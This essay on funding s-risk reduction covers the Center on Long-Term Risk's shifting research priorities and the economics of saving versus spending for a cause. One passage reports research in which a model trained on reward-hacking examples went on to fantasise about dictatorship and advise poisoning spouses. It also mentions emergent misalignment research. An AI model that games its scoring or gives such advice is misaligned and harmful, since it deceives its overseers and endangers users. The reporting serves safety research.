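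During 2022 CLR also moved from explaining why AI systems might fight to assessing specific ways to prevent conflict. These included surrogate goals, keeping AI systems from acquiring a preference for conflict, preventing races to make binding demands first, and a manual for people who oversee AI training. Its researchers started testing how language models behave in situations that call for cooperation. In 2024 Mia Taylor extended this work with the measurement agenda, which proposed tests for traits such as spite. CLR's *Research* page now lists that agenda as superseded.

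### Clifton's departure

Clifton gave his reasons in an announcement by the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025). For six years he had thought that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world. After about a year of careful thought and discussion, he had become increasingly convinced, with "no small sense of loss", that people are clueless about whether interventions to reduce s-risks raise or lower expected total suffering. He thought it plausible that the same is true of efforts to improve total welfare, so moving to another longtermist cause would not obviously have helped.

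CLR had been interested in the problem for longer. In 2021, after extensive discussions of how efforts to shape the long-term future could do unintended harm, some of its staff began to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. CLR lost its director because of those doubts more than three years later.

The other three members of the conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board still supported the earlier priorities. One reason to side with the conceptual researchers is that they had probably studied the question most closely. But people who find abstract arguments convincing are also more likely to join such a team, and the four were close colleagues, so their views were not independent. The staff who disagreed may have been biased too, since accepting the argument could have meant giving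 up their work.

Clifton stayed at CLR part-time, mostly to help with the handover, and spent the rest of his time at Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker. He was to lead its animal welfare grants and help with those on AI. He thought his moral views as a whole were more likely to support animal welfare work than his previous work, but that cluelessness might undermine the case for this too. Polaris had not changed its view of cluelessness. It was starting animal welfare grants on a small scale as "worldview diversification", dividing money between causes that rest on different moral or factual assumptions. The new grants are therefore poor evidence that funders were giving up on s-risks.

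Tristan Cook became managing director and Taylor interim research director. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They also accepted that robustness is a particular problem for s-risk work because the outcomes it aims to prevent are so unlikely. If an intervention lowers the chance of such an outcome by one in a million, a small side effect on a likelier outcome could matter more. They remained convinced that the work should continue, and planned to revise CLR's strategy to account for this problem and recent progress in AI.

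Taylor had given herself four months to decide whether to commit for longer. She left at the end of August 2025 to join Forethought because she expected to do more good working on other longtermist priorities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) reported that staff and board had identified several options for its research priorities and leadership but had not yet chosen between them. DiGiovanni stayed and now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). He had accepted much the same argument as Clifton, so the argument alone does not explain who left.

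### Personas, bargaining proposals and strategic readiness

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for 2025, Taylor and Cook assumed that many promising ways of reducing s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. The Center therefore wanted to be known by the end of that year as a leader in one relevant area of research. It called this work capacity-building research, by which it meant experiments on language models that outsiders would recognise as useful and that would develop its staff's skills.

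The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to study personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to appear together in a model. It wants to know how malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in models, and how to steer models away from them. The subject gave it a much larger audience. Few people responded to its 2022 series of posts on when technical work could reduce conflict between AI systems, but after its researchers helped to discover emergent misalignment, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others did follow-up work.

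In a related experiment, Taylor and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poetry. After this training, one of the models, GPT-4.1, also produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and advised users to poison their husbands.

Popular subjects have a drawback for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), because large companies may study them anyway, for reasons unrelated to s-risks. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* reported that its publications that year had mostly been about controlling which traits a model generalises, and that it had recently decided to focus on malevolent personas specifically. This brings the programme closer to the old priority of finding out how an AI system might come to want suffering.

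CLR's work on bargaining became more cautious. In December 2025 it planned to turn its draft proposals on SPIs into concrete requests to AI companies. At its February 2026 workshop, outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that reveal unambiguously bad behaviour. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April, took up both suggestions. It still includes a pitch to companies, but without requests for expensive or far-reaching changes to how they train AI. CLR also hopes to leave some less urgent questions to AI assistants, although it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

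One reader of the agenda complained that the line of research seemed "in the weeds" and asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni answered that they probably will use SPIs by default, but that people or earlier AI systems might remove the option by mistake. That risk might make the work urgent, though CLR has less to add the more likely the default is.

Strategic readiness, the third strand of work after Clifton's departure, is research on when and how to intervene so as to robustly reduce s-risks. The researchers plan for different scenarios, including ones in which advanced AI arrives soon. They look for ways that CLR's own projects could backfire, and for events that would show that a project had become safe to carry out. Suppose CLR had a proposal ready for AI systems that can bind their owners to agreements. It might hold the proposal back while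 companies are still experimenting with such systems, and send it out once a company announces that it will sell one, so that the proposal arrives before customers depend on the system.

This approach doesn't fit neatly under either a patient or an urgent strategy, because most of the preparation happens now but the date of the direct work depends on events. Outsiders can't tell how specific the conditions for acting are, because much of the research is private. The Center on Long-Term Risk also needs enough staff to respond in time. In December 2025, it planned to hire one researcher to ensure continuity in this area. Its summer update listed only two research streams, personas and SPIs, though one of its eight summer fellows was working on s-risk strategy.

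Hiring has been slow in general. For 2026, CLR wanted one to three more researchers for experiments, one for strategic readiness, a community coordinator, and enough money for twelve months of reserves. By the summer, one person had joined the personas team and another had gone on a sabbatical that might become permanent. CLR responded to its staff shortage with a four-week online course on SPIs, partly to find people to hire, and a programme for affiliates who work independently. DiGiovanni has published plans for the SPI work in 2027, warning that CLR "wouldn't be surprised" if its priorities changed.

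### A different path at the Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), where Baumann made his case for patience, officially began work in 2020 with what it calls an open-ended research programme. Baumann argued there that animal advocacy matters for the long-term future, because the future will go badly without enough concern for nonhuman beings. He also wrote about political discourse. In 2022 CRS published two books, Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*.

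These subjects go out of date more slowly than tests of a particular language model, so people who expect s-risks to lie far in the future have good reason to prefer them. However, it is harder to tell whether such work has succeeded. Researchers may be able to measure within weeks whether a new training method makes a model less spiteful, but a book on better politics could take decades to influence anything that matters for s-risks.

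The two organisations also differed on publicity. CLR thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, so it left much of its research unpublished. In 2022 CRS advertised for a communications manager to bring its mission to broader audiences. Both positions are reasonable, and they may be compatible, since a book on moral concern for animals contains much less information that could be misused than a study of which threats would work best.

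However, CRS isn't an independent comparison. Baumann sat on CLR's board in 2021 and 2022. He also introduced the term "surrogate goals" in 2017 and co-wrote a 2020 essay on malevolent people that CLR lists among its research. Polaris isn't independent of CLR either, because Clifton worked for both. When two of these organisations agree, it may only be because the same people advise them.

### Four explanations for the changes

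CLR could have changed direction so often for several reasons, and more than one of them may be true.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The earlier work was premature | Old research falls out of use, and its replacement relies on facts or tools that nobody had before |
| Learning worked as intended | Staff expect to change course, and new projects build on old results |
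| Staff turnover changed the priorities | Topics end when particular people leave, although nobody has found fault with the work |
| New opportunities opened | Changes follow events outside the organisation |

Some of the older research is still in use. CLR says Clifton's agenda on conflict remains influential, especially on its SPI work. A commenter on his departure thought the agenda read even better in 2025 than when he wrote it. Surrogate goals have lasted longest. Oesterheld proposed them in 2016, he and a co-author had developed them into a formal theory by 2021, and by 2024 he and others were testing ways to build them into language models. Research on malevolence has returned several times, first as work on spite, then in the measurement agenda and now in the study of personas.

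Other work has become less relevant. CLR calls its 2020 list of priorities outdated, though it says several of the areas are still relevant. Its catalogue of 140 outputs includes essays on economic growth, AI forecasting and alien civilisations that fall outside both current research agendas. Some of these essays were useful to other people, but donors who funded them to reduce s-risks may not have got much for their money.

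The continued use of surrogate goals doesn't prove that an early start was worthwhile, because the dates are consistent with two explanations. Researchers might have come up with the idea in a few months in 2023, when they had working language models, and been ready for experiments just as soon. Or the formal theory may have needed the years in between, which would be a case of what Ord calls serial depth.

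There is better evidence that CLR expected to learn, since Taylor designed the measurement agenda with a major change of direction in mind. The change came within about a year, and her team's experience with experiments on language models was useful for studying personas. This is only a weak test, since almost anyone could have predicted that a small research group would change its plans. If CLR were getting closer to the right priorities, one might expect each change to be smaller than the last, but there is little sign of this yet.

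Clifton learned something too, but not in the way research is usually thought to progress. If he is right, waiting would not have shown whether the earlier work did more good than harm, so the problem was not simply that it came too early. His conclusion supports saving for later s-risk work only if the uncertainty will eventually shrink.

Some changes in priorities came from staff turnover rather than new findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote much of CLR's work on AI forecasting, left for OpenAI in early 2022 because that work benefits from being inside an AI company. Forecasting then faded from CLR's plans, although nobody had shown that it was useless for s-risks. Departures in 2024 and 2025 also led CLR to cut back its community-building. But CLR's tests of language models began under Clifton in 2022, and its research on personas continued after Taylor left, so neither Clifton's departure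 nor Taylor's explains the turn to experiments.

New opportunities probably explain that turn best. There was little to test until language models could negotiate or describe their own values, and AI companies had no reason to discuss bargaining methods before they had systems that might bargain. CRS saw the same progress in AI up to 2022 and still put its effort into books and essays on politics, so outside events didn't determine the choice. An organisation also needed people who could run experiments and wanted to.

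Learning and new opportunities together explain the main changes at CLR better than the theory that everything before 2022 was premature. Staff turnover seems to have determined which topics disappeared and how fast the rest moved. This judgement rests on a handful of events, and someone who gave more weight to the abandoned essays could reasonably disagree.

### Why this evidence is weak

Nearly everything outsiders know about these changes comes from the organisations themselves, often from documents that also ask for money. CLR has been fairly open about this problem. In its review of 2021, it admitted that its research was not systematically evaluated, especially by outside peers, because it lacked the staff to do this as planned. It has since collected more feedback by submitting papers to journals and conferences and asking outside researchers to comment on drafts. But it also reported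 that it had not shared a significant majority of its 2022 research with its intended audience.

Some outside opinion of CLR is lukewarm. In a testimonial that CLR published in its 2022 fundraiser, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress that he could recognise, and that nobody else was even trying to do its job. He would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he saw as obvious dead ends. Including these criticisms made the testimonial more credible, but it is still one person's impression.

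There is no comparison group either. A fair test would need a similar organisation that had saved its money from 2014 onwards and started its research in 2024. If CLR had published nothing of value, it might have closed, and nobody would now be studying its history. This makes early research look better than it was. The policy of keeping research private could make it look worse, because the most important results may be unpublished.

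CLR's record should only slightly raise a donor's confidence that early s-risk research is useful. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that such research is mostly useful and that it is mostly wasted. With evidence this selective, it seems realistic to treat CLR's record as 1.2 times as likely if the research is mostly useful, which would raise the donor's confidence from 50 to about 55 per cent. If the record were three times as likely in that case, the donor's confidence should rise to 75 per cent.

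### The patient and the urgent reading

Patient donors can point out that anyone who saved their money in 2020 would choose much better projects today. That donor would know that language models came to dominate AI, which traits researchers can measure in those models, and which proposals interest the companies that build them. They could also have learned, without paying for it, that experienced researchers at CLR had come to doubt whether its work did any good. CLR postponed its requests to AI companies after a single workshop in 2026. If the people who know most about SPIs aren't ready to ask for much, a donor who knows less should hesitate to pay for a campaign.

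On this reading, even the successes are evidence for patience. Emergent misalignment became a major research topic because it interested many people with no special concern for s-risks, who would have kept studying it without CLR. The earlier theories of AI conflict attracted little attention when CLR published them. A fund could have waited for the subject to become popular and then hired people to work on its neglected parts.

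Urgent donors can answer that the savers would have relied on other people's spending. Somebody had to employ Oesterheld in 2016 and pay for the first tests of language models in 2022. Cook, who now runs CLR, arrived as a summer fellow in 2021, and two other fellows from that year also took permanent positions. Without that early spending, there might be no organisation in 2026 for a patient donor to fund. The shortages of money in 2022 and staff in 2026 suggest that a research group can weaken quickly and take years to recover.

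The urgent reading is also stronger if the AI transition is near. About eight years passed between the idea of surrogate goals and the experiments on language models that were under way in 2024, and more than three years passed between the organisation's first systematic work on deep uncertainty and its change of leadership. An organisation that learns at this pace has time for several more changes of direction before 2045, but barely one before 2028. If the transition is near, the best available version of an idea has to reach AI companies soon, even if a better version would follow later.

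CLR's history supports early spending on research and researchers more than early direct work. CLR has spent most of its time studying risks, developing possible interventions and training people, which are investments that a patient strategy also includes. It has made few attempts to change how AI companies or governments behave, and the proposals it drafted for companies in 2025 had become a research agenda by April 2026. Nobody therefore knows whether a campaign for surrogate goals in 2020 would have failed, done harm or persuaded a company while the subject was still obscure. A donor who wants to fund such a campaign now can learn from CLR's research where it might go wrong, but has no earlier campaign to learn from.

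## Investment returns, discounting and the pace of spending

A donor who waits for researchers to learn more can earn a return on the money in the meantime. MacAskill guessed that this return may matter less than his other considerations, but anyone who saves still needs to know how quickly to spend the money.

### What a patient donor gains by saving

People charge interest on loans partly because they generally want good things sooner rather than later. A donor who cares as much about suffering in 2060 as about suffering this year can collect that interest without minding the wait. Other funders of the same cause may also be impatient. If so, they will spend more in the early years and less in the later ones than the patient donor would like, and the donor can make up for this by saving.

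*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) models two funders of one cause who differ only in their budgets and their patience. Both earn the same return, and each extra dollar spent in a given year does less good than the one before. In the simplest equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither funder wants to change), the impatient funder pays for everything until their money runs out, and then the patient funder takes over. This happens no matter how small the difference in patience is.

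Suppose the impatient funder has $9 million and discounts future benefits at 5 per cent a year, while the patient one has $1 million and discounts them at 1 per cent. If doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar, the patient funder waits about 61 years before spending anything under Trammell's formulas. With equal budgets, the wait is about 24 years. The impatient funder benefits from going first, because it knows the patient funder will pay later and can therefore spend faster and stop sooner. If both had to commit to their plans at the same moment, the $1 million fund would wait 77 years instead of about 61.

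In this model, a law that forces funds to pay out a minimum share each year can hurt a small patient funder almost as much as confiscation, because the funder must spend money in years that others are already funding. Two American senators proposed such payout rules for donor-advised funds in 2021.

Waits of this length make little sense for s-risks. The model assumes that both funders can keep buying the same good forever, but a lock-in could end the chance to do anything long before 61 years have passed. It also assumes that an impatient funder covers the early years, which suffering reducers can't count on in such a small field. They can still use the model's more general lesson, which is to find out when others will spend, and to save for the times when money will be scarce.

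Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor giving $10 billion to poor people, who invest it at 7 per cent a year, as a patient foundation might have done. The example weakens the case for saving on behalf of people alive today, since they could do the saving themselves if they wanted to. Most victims of s-risks don't exist yet and can't invest for themselves, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

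### How much of a fund to spend each year

Economists have a standard rule for how fast to spend a fund. It goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928, and Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on charitable investing, applies it to donors in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*. The rule uses three numbers:

- *r* is the yearly return on the fund.
- *d* is the yearly discount rate. For someone who doesn't favour the present for its own sake, it covers the chance that the fund disappears or comes to serve other aims, or that events settle the outcome it was meant to influence.
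- *e* measures diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending divides the value of the next dollar by 2 to the power *e*, so the value halves if *e* is 1 and falls by about 29 per cent if *e* is 0.5.

A plan is best when moving a dollar from one year to another would no longer help. A saved dollar grows by *r* in a year but loses *d* to discounting, so the value of the last dollar spent has to fall by *r* − *d* each year to keep the donor indifferent. It falls at that rate if spending grows by (*r* − *d*)/*e*. A donor who always spends the same share of the fund will see both the fund and the spending grow by *r* minus that share. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

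share to spend each year = (*d* − (1 − *e*)*r*) / *e*.

If *e* is 1, the spending rate doesn't depend on the return, and the donor spends a share *d* of the fund each year. Ignoring investment growth, a donor whose *d* is 2 per cent spends about 18 per cent of the fund's starting value in ten years, and one whose *d* is 10 per cent spends about 63 per cent.

| Diminishing returns (*e*) | *d* = 3%, *r* = 5% | *d* = 3%, *r* = 7% | *d* = 10%, *r* = 5% | *d* = 10%, *r* = 7% |
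|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | −1% | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

A higher return is a reason to save more only if *e* is below 1. If *e* is 2, extra money in later years does so little good that a donor who expects high returns should spend faster now.

Dickens leaves changing opportunities out of *d* because they alter how much good a dollar does, not how much that good is worth. One reader of his essay asked whether the same was true of most of the other factors he includes. How a factor is classified affects the pace of spending. If each dollar achieves 3 per cent less every year, this is equivalent to lowering *r* by 3 points, which changes nothing when *e* is 1. But a 3 per cent chance each year that all further work becomes useless raises both *d* and the share to spend by 3 points. A possible lock-in is therefore a much better reason to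 spend quickly than gradually rising costs.

Nobody can observe *d* directly. In *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Dickens suggests starting from the discount rate implied by market returns and adjusting it for the ways philanthropists differ from ordinary investors. For s-risks, most of the difficulty is in making this adjustment, because share prices provide very little information about when AI systems will settle on a way of bargaining. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* similarly acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

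The exact spending schedule may not matter very much. Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, found that the best schedule did 19 to 29 per cent more good than spending at a constant rate, depending on the cause. A donor could easily lose more than that by choosing the wrong intervention.

### When delay has no end

The negative share in the table means that there is no best plan. With *e* at 0.5, *d* at 3 per cent and *r* at 7 per cent, spending more slowly is always better, so a donor who plans to pay out 1 per cent a year would do better with half a per cent, and better still with a tenth. Yet a fund that never pays out does no good. Trammell's general condition for avoiding this problem is that *d* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*r*, which here is 3.5 per cent.

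The philosopher Michael Plant called the same trap the "philanthropist's paradox". A donor leaves money in a trust, with instructions to invest it until it can do the most good. Whenever the trustees consider spending, a few more years of growth look better, so they never spend. Plant mentions that they could escape the paradox if the trust became rich enough to solve all the world's problems, or if the universe were about to end and further delay would leave nobody to help.

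The trap is worse for donors who care only about people alive at the time of the decision. If a fund doubles every fifty years, it will be sixteen times larger after two centuries, but everyone it was meant to help will be dead. Plant suggests that donors commit in advance to a spending date. Suffering reducers mostly avoid this version of the trap because they also care about future victims.

They can also escape the original paradox more easily, because neither high returns nor good opportunities last forever. At 7 per cent a year, $1 million would become about $650 trillion in three centuries, several times what the whole world now produces in a year. The chance to reduce an s-risk also ends at some point. If *e* is 1 and a donor knew that the last useful year was twenty years away, with no other reason to discount, the best plan would be to spend a twentieth of the original sum each year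 plus the returns on that twentieth. If the date were uncertain, with a steady 10 per cent yearly chance of settlement, the donor would spend 10 per cent of the remaining money each year. In practice the chance isn't steady. Someone who expects an AI transition in either 2028 or 2045 should spend quickly before the first date and slow down if it passes without a transition.

### Risky returns and interest rates

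The rule treats *r* as a safe return, but safe investments rarely pay 7 per cent. Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, thought this was a problem for the view that markets are impatient. At the time, thirty-year bonds paid 1 to 2 per cent and an Austrian hundred-year bond paid 0.88 per cent. If most people were that impatient, a patient donor should have been able to earn much more without taking risks.

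He suggested that ordinary savers may be patient enough to keep rates low, because a 200-year return is the product of ten consecutive 20-year returns, and plenty of people save for 20 years. Donors who wanted a decent return therefore had to buy risky assets such as shares, and any advantage they had over other investors probably came from their willingness to take risks.

Risk matters because of diminishing returns. A fund that doubles gains less than it loses by falling to nothing, since the extra money goes to weaker projects. Baumann accounts for this with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that an investor would find as good as the risky one. If the logarithm of a fund's yearly growth has an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and *g* measures aversion to risk, the certainty equivalent is

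exp(*m* + (1 − *g*)*s*²/2) − 1.

In his example, an investor borrows to buy twice as many shares as they could otherwise afford, with *m* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.4. The expected return is exp(0.02 + 0.08) − 1, or 10.5 per cent. But for a donor with *g* = 0.5, the return is worth only exp(0.02 + 0.04) − 1, or about 6 per cent. He also considers ordinary shares bought without borrowing, with *m* = 0.03 and *s* = 0.2.

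| Risk aversion (*g*) | Ordinary shares | Shares with borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | −5.8% |

At *g* = 1 the extra borrowing already does more harm than good. If a donor dislikes risk only because additional money does less good, *g* equals *e* in the spending rule, and the certainty equivalent can replace *r*. This substitution can determine whether the rule gives an answer at all. With *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 4 per cent, a donor who used the expected return of 10.5 per cent would get a negative share and wait for ever, while one who used the certainty equivalent of 6 per cent would spend 2 per cent a year.

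Patience alone is no reason to take more investment risk. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* applies a formula that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969. It sets the share of a fund in risky assets equal to their extra expected return divided by *g* times *s*², where *g* is the donor's aversion to risk and *s* is the standard deviation of the risky assets' returns. The formula does not include the discount rate, so a donor's patience does not change the result. If shares return 4 percentage points more than safe assets and *s* is 0.2, a donor with *g* = 1 should hold 100 per cent in shares, and one with *g* = 0.5 should borrow to hold 200 per cent. These textbook answers leave out crashes worse than the model allows and lenders who demand repayment when prices are lowest.

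Dickens replied in a comment on Baumann's post that low interest rates might not last. If they rose, the average rate over a long wait could still be high enough to justify investing. He admitted that he couldn't reconcile widespread impatience with safe returns close to zero or negative after inflation.

Rates have risen a lot since then. Thirty-year American government bonds paid about 5 per cent at times in 2023 and 2025. Those protected against inflation paid about 2.5 per cent above inflation in 2025, up from slightly below zero in 2020. Borrowing costs were still high in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Higher rates remove much of the puzzle that Baumann pointed to, but they don't show that people became less patient, because central banks raised them mainly to fight inflation.

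Donors who expect rates to rise also need to avoid locking in today's rates. If a hundred-year bond pays 0.88 per cent and the market rate for such bonds rises to 2.5 per cent, its price falls by about 59 per cent. Only someone who had held short-term bonds and kept reinvesting the money would have benefited from Dickens's scenario.

### Neglected work and new money from AI companies

Baumann's strongest reason for spending now was that s-risk work may never be so neglected again. A gift of $100,000 adds 10 per cent to the budget of a $1 million field but only 1 per cent to that of a $10 million one. If *e* is 1, a tenfold rise in other people's spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth. Investing for ten years at 5 per cent makes up for very little of this, because it multiplies the money by only 1.6.

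Such a rise looks possible in late 2026, because many people at AI companies are about to have a lot to give away. Anthropic sold its first public shares in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company would add roughly $53 billion. A separate company fund holds 5 per cent of the shares. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they are not legally bound to. OpenAI has also let current and former staff donate shares (Storyboard18, *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay*, 2025).

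Much of this money will probably go to causes close to s-risks. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the money is expected to go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. KSL names global health, animal welfare and AI safety as likely beneficiaries but doesn't mention s-risks.

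Even so, a very small amount of money would transform the field. One ten-thousandth of the employees' pledged shares would be worth $2.3 million, nearly six times what the Center on Long-Term Risk aimed to raise for 2026. The Center's work on personas and bargaining between AI systems could also attract donors who have never heard of s-risks.

The money won't arrive at once. Most holders can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year for most of theirs, as Canelakes explains. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying charities. So a dollar for s-risk research may do more good in the next several months than it will for a long time afterwards.

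A donor can have reason to spend now even if they think funding for s-risk work will probably not grow. Suppose that funding either stays the same over the next two years or rises fourfold, that savings earn 5 per cent a year, and that *e* is 1. A dollar saved for two years grows to $1.10, but if funding has risen, each dollar does only a quarter as much good. Saving is worse than spending now if the chance of the fourfold rise is above about 12 per cent.

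A shortage of staff weakens this argument, because such a small field may not be able to use much more money this year. If the Center can't find suitable researchers, a second grant for salaries will end up as savings anyway. Early money is probably best spent training people who could use later donations well. New donors may also compete for the same researchers and draw some of them into other work on AI safety, which would be another reason to train more now.

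### Investments that pay off when AI advances fast

Donors who save must decide what to invest in. Some might prefer shares in AI companies and chipmakers to an index fund because they expect these shares to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when they would most want to spend the money. Baumann allows that a sudden acceleration in growth, perhaps from transformative AI, could bring both high investment returns and unusually good opportunities to influence the future.

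Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. An index fund doubles either way, so each dollar invested does an expected 0.5 × 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 4 units of good. An AI-heavy fund grows 3.5-fold if progress is fast and halves if it is slow. Its average growth is the same, but each dollar invested does an expected 0.5 × 3.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 units of good.

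The result depends on money being more useful when progress is fast. If a dollar does only half as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, the index fund achieves 1.5 and the AI-heavy fund about 1.1. This could easily happen, because fast progress might leave too little time to spend the money well, or new rulers might seize it. Fast progress would also enrich AI-company staff, so s-risk work could receive far more donations in the same future where the AI-heavy fund pays off, making each extra dollar less useful. The example also treats every dollar within a given future as equally useful, and accounting for diminishing returns would make the AI-heavy fund look worse.

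AI share prices are also an unreliable measure of AI progress. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5 per cent of its value between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). That same autumn, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares to worries about data-centre construction and export rules, and to the sudden downfall of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, the Nasdaq index rose by roughly 6 per cent in a day.

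Shares pay off only if events turn out better for shareholders than the market expected. Even if AI advances faster than almost anyone predicted, competition, regulation or a change of management could keep profits low. A donor who buys shares to bet on AI progress is therefore also betting on these other factors, and would do better to spread the money across chipmakers, energy suppliers and AI companies than to invest in a single company.

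Suffering reducers should also consider what their likely allies own. The fortunes of potential donors at Anthropic rise and fall with AI shares. Canelakes calculates that a fall in Anthropic's share price reduced the company's charitable commitments by about $12 billion in the two trading days after an estimate put them at $156 billion. If those donors come to support s-risk work, a saver with different investments could keep researchers employed through a crash. An ordinary index fund gives only partial protection, because AI companies make up so much of the market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 11.6 per cent during the weeks of Nvidia's collapse, although CBS News reported that most shares outside technology rose on one of the worst days.

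## Whether saved money and influence would survive an AI transition

An AI transition could make a fund useless without shrinking it, whereas an owner whose fund shrinks in a stock market crash can wait for prices to recover. Savings can reduce suffering after the transition only if four conditions hold.

1. The wealth still exists. It might not if the companies behind the shares have failed, or if a war has destroyed their factories and data centres.
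2. The saver still legally owns it. A new regime can seize a fund, and an old one can tax most of it away.
3. It still buys something that affects suffering. Money is no help if the people or AI systems that decide how to treat digital minds want nothing that a charity can pay for.
4. The saver's share of the world's wealth has not become negligible. If a fund grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold, other owners can easily outbid it.

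Expropriation here means losing saved wealth or its power to buy influence, whether through seizure, taxation, inflation or a change of regime.

Because all four conditions have to hold, a fairly good chance of each can still give a poor chance overall. If each has an 85 per cent chance, given that the ones before it hold, the savings have about a 52 per cent chance of being usable. In the earlier example with a 40 per cent chance of early settlement, holding money until after the transition made sense only if the savings had more than a 58 per cent chance of being usable. Each condition would need about an 87 per cent chance to reach that figure.

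### What happened to savings in past upheavals

American investors have been unusually lucky. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compares share prices in 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, more than those of any other country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8 per cent. At those rates, leaving out dividends, a dollar would grow over 75 years to about $23.50 in the United States and $1.80 in the median country.

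Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, estimated how often patient investors lose money by simulating thirty-year investments. They used about 2,700 combined years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure that many earlier studies left out. Investors lost money after inflation 12.1 per cent of the time, and the unluckiest 1 per cent kept no more than 14 cents of each dollar. With American data alone, the estimated chance of a loss would have been 1.2 per cent.

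Investors have sometimes lost everything they held in a national stock market. Investment Officer, a financial news site, lists total losses in Russia in 1917 and 2022 and in China in 1949. In 2022 the Russian companies still existed, and foreign shareholders still owned their shares on paper but could not sell them. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) covers 35 markets, some since 1900. Three total losses in at most 4,410 market-years give a base rate of at least 2 per cent per market over thirty years.

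The true rate depends on what counts as a wipeout. Jorion and Goetzmann assumed that investors lost three quarters of their money when a market closed for good. Bialkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, assume they lost all of it. They don't treat the new shares in Shanghai as a continuation of the old ones, because trading ended in 1949 and the present exchange opened only in December 1990. They would also count Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940 as total losses, because ownership means little under a regime that can strip anyone of their rights. Adding those three doubles the base rate to about 4 per cent. This is probably too pessimistic for the average investor, since many French shareholders kept their property, and Bialkowski and Ronn describe their assumption as an upper bound.

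Governments have also taken wealth without closing any exchange. Baumann points out that states in both world wars needed so much money that they usually expropriated the owners of capital, through taxes, printed money or compulsory bonds that they never repaid. The German hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923 destroyed the value of German bonds. Even shares mostly lost more than 75 per cent of their real value in such episodes, according to Global Financial Data's *GFD Guide to Total Returns*.

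In the past, savers had only weak warning to get out before a stock market closed. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of Jorion and Goetzmann's study, reports that markets that closed for good had fallen by 27 per cent in the year before, compared with 16 per cent for markets that closed and later recovered.

Spreading money across countries worked much better. According to figures in MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom*, Russia made up no more than 9 per cent of the world's stock market in 1900, so a global investor could have lost their entire Russian holding and still been comfortable. In Jorion and Goetzmann's earlier calculation, assuming that failed markets lost half their value lowered the return on a world index only from 4.86 to 4.74 per cent a year. Over 75 years, that difference reduces an investor's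 final sum by about 8 per cent.

But this protection depends on some countries escaping the disaster. Global Financial Data's *Stock Market Closures* describes how stock exchanges closed around the world in 1914. An AI transition might resemble 1914 more than the Russian Revolution, by affecting many countries at once. If one government or AI system gains control everywhere, a fund that holds shares in forty countries is no safer than one that holds shares in a single country. The historical base rate is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the danger from a transition.

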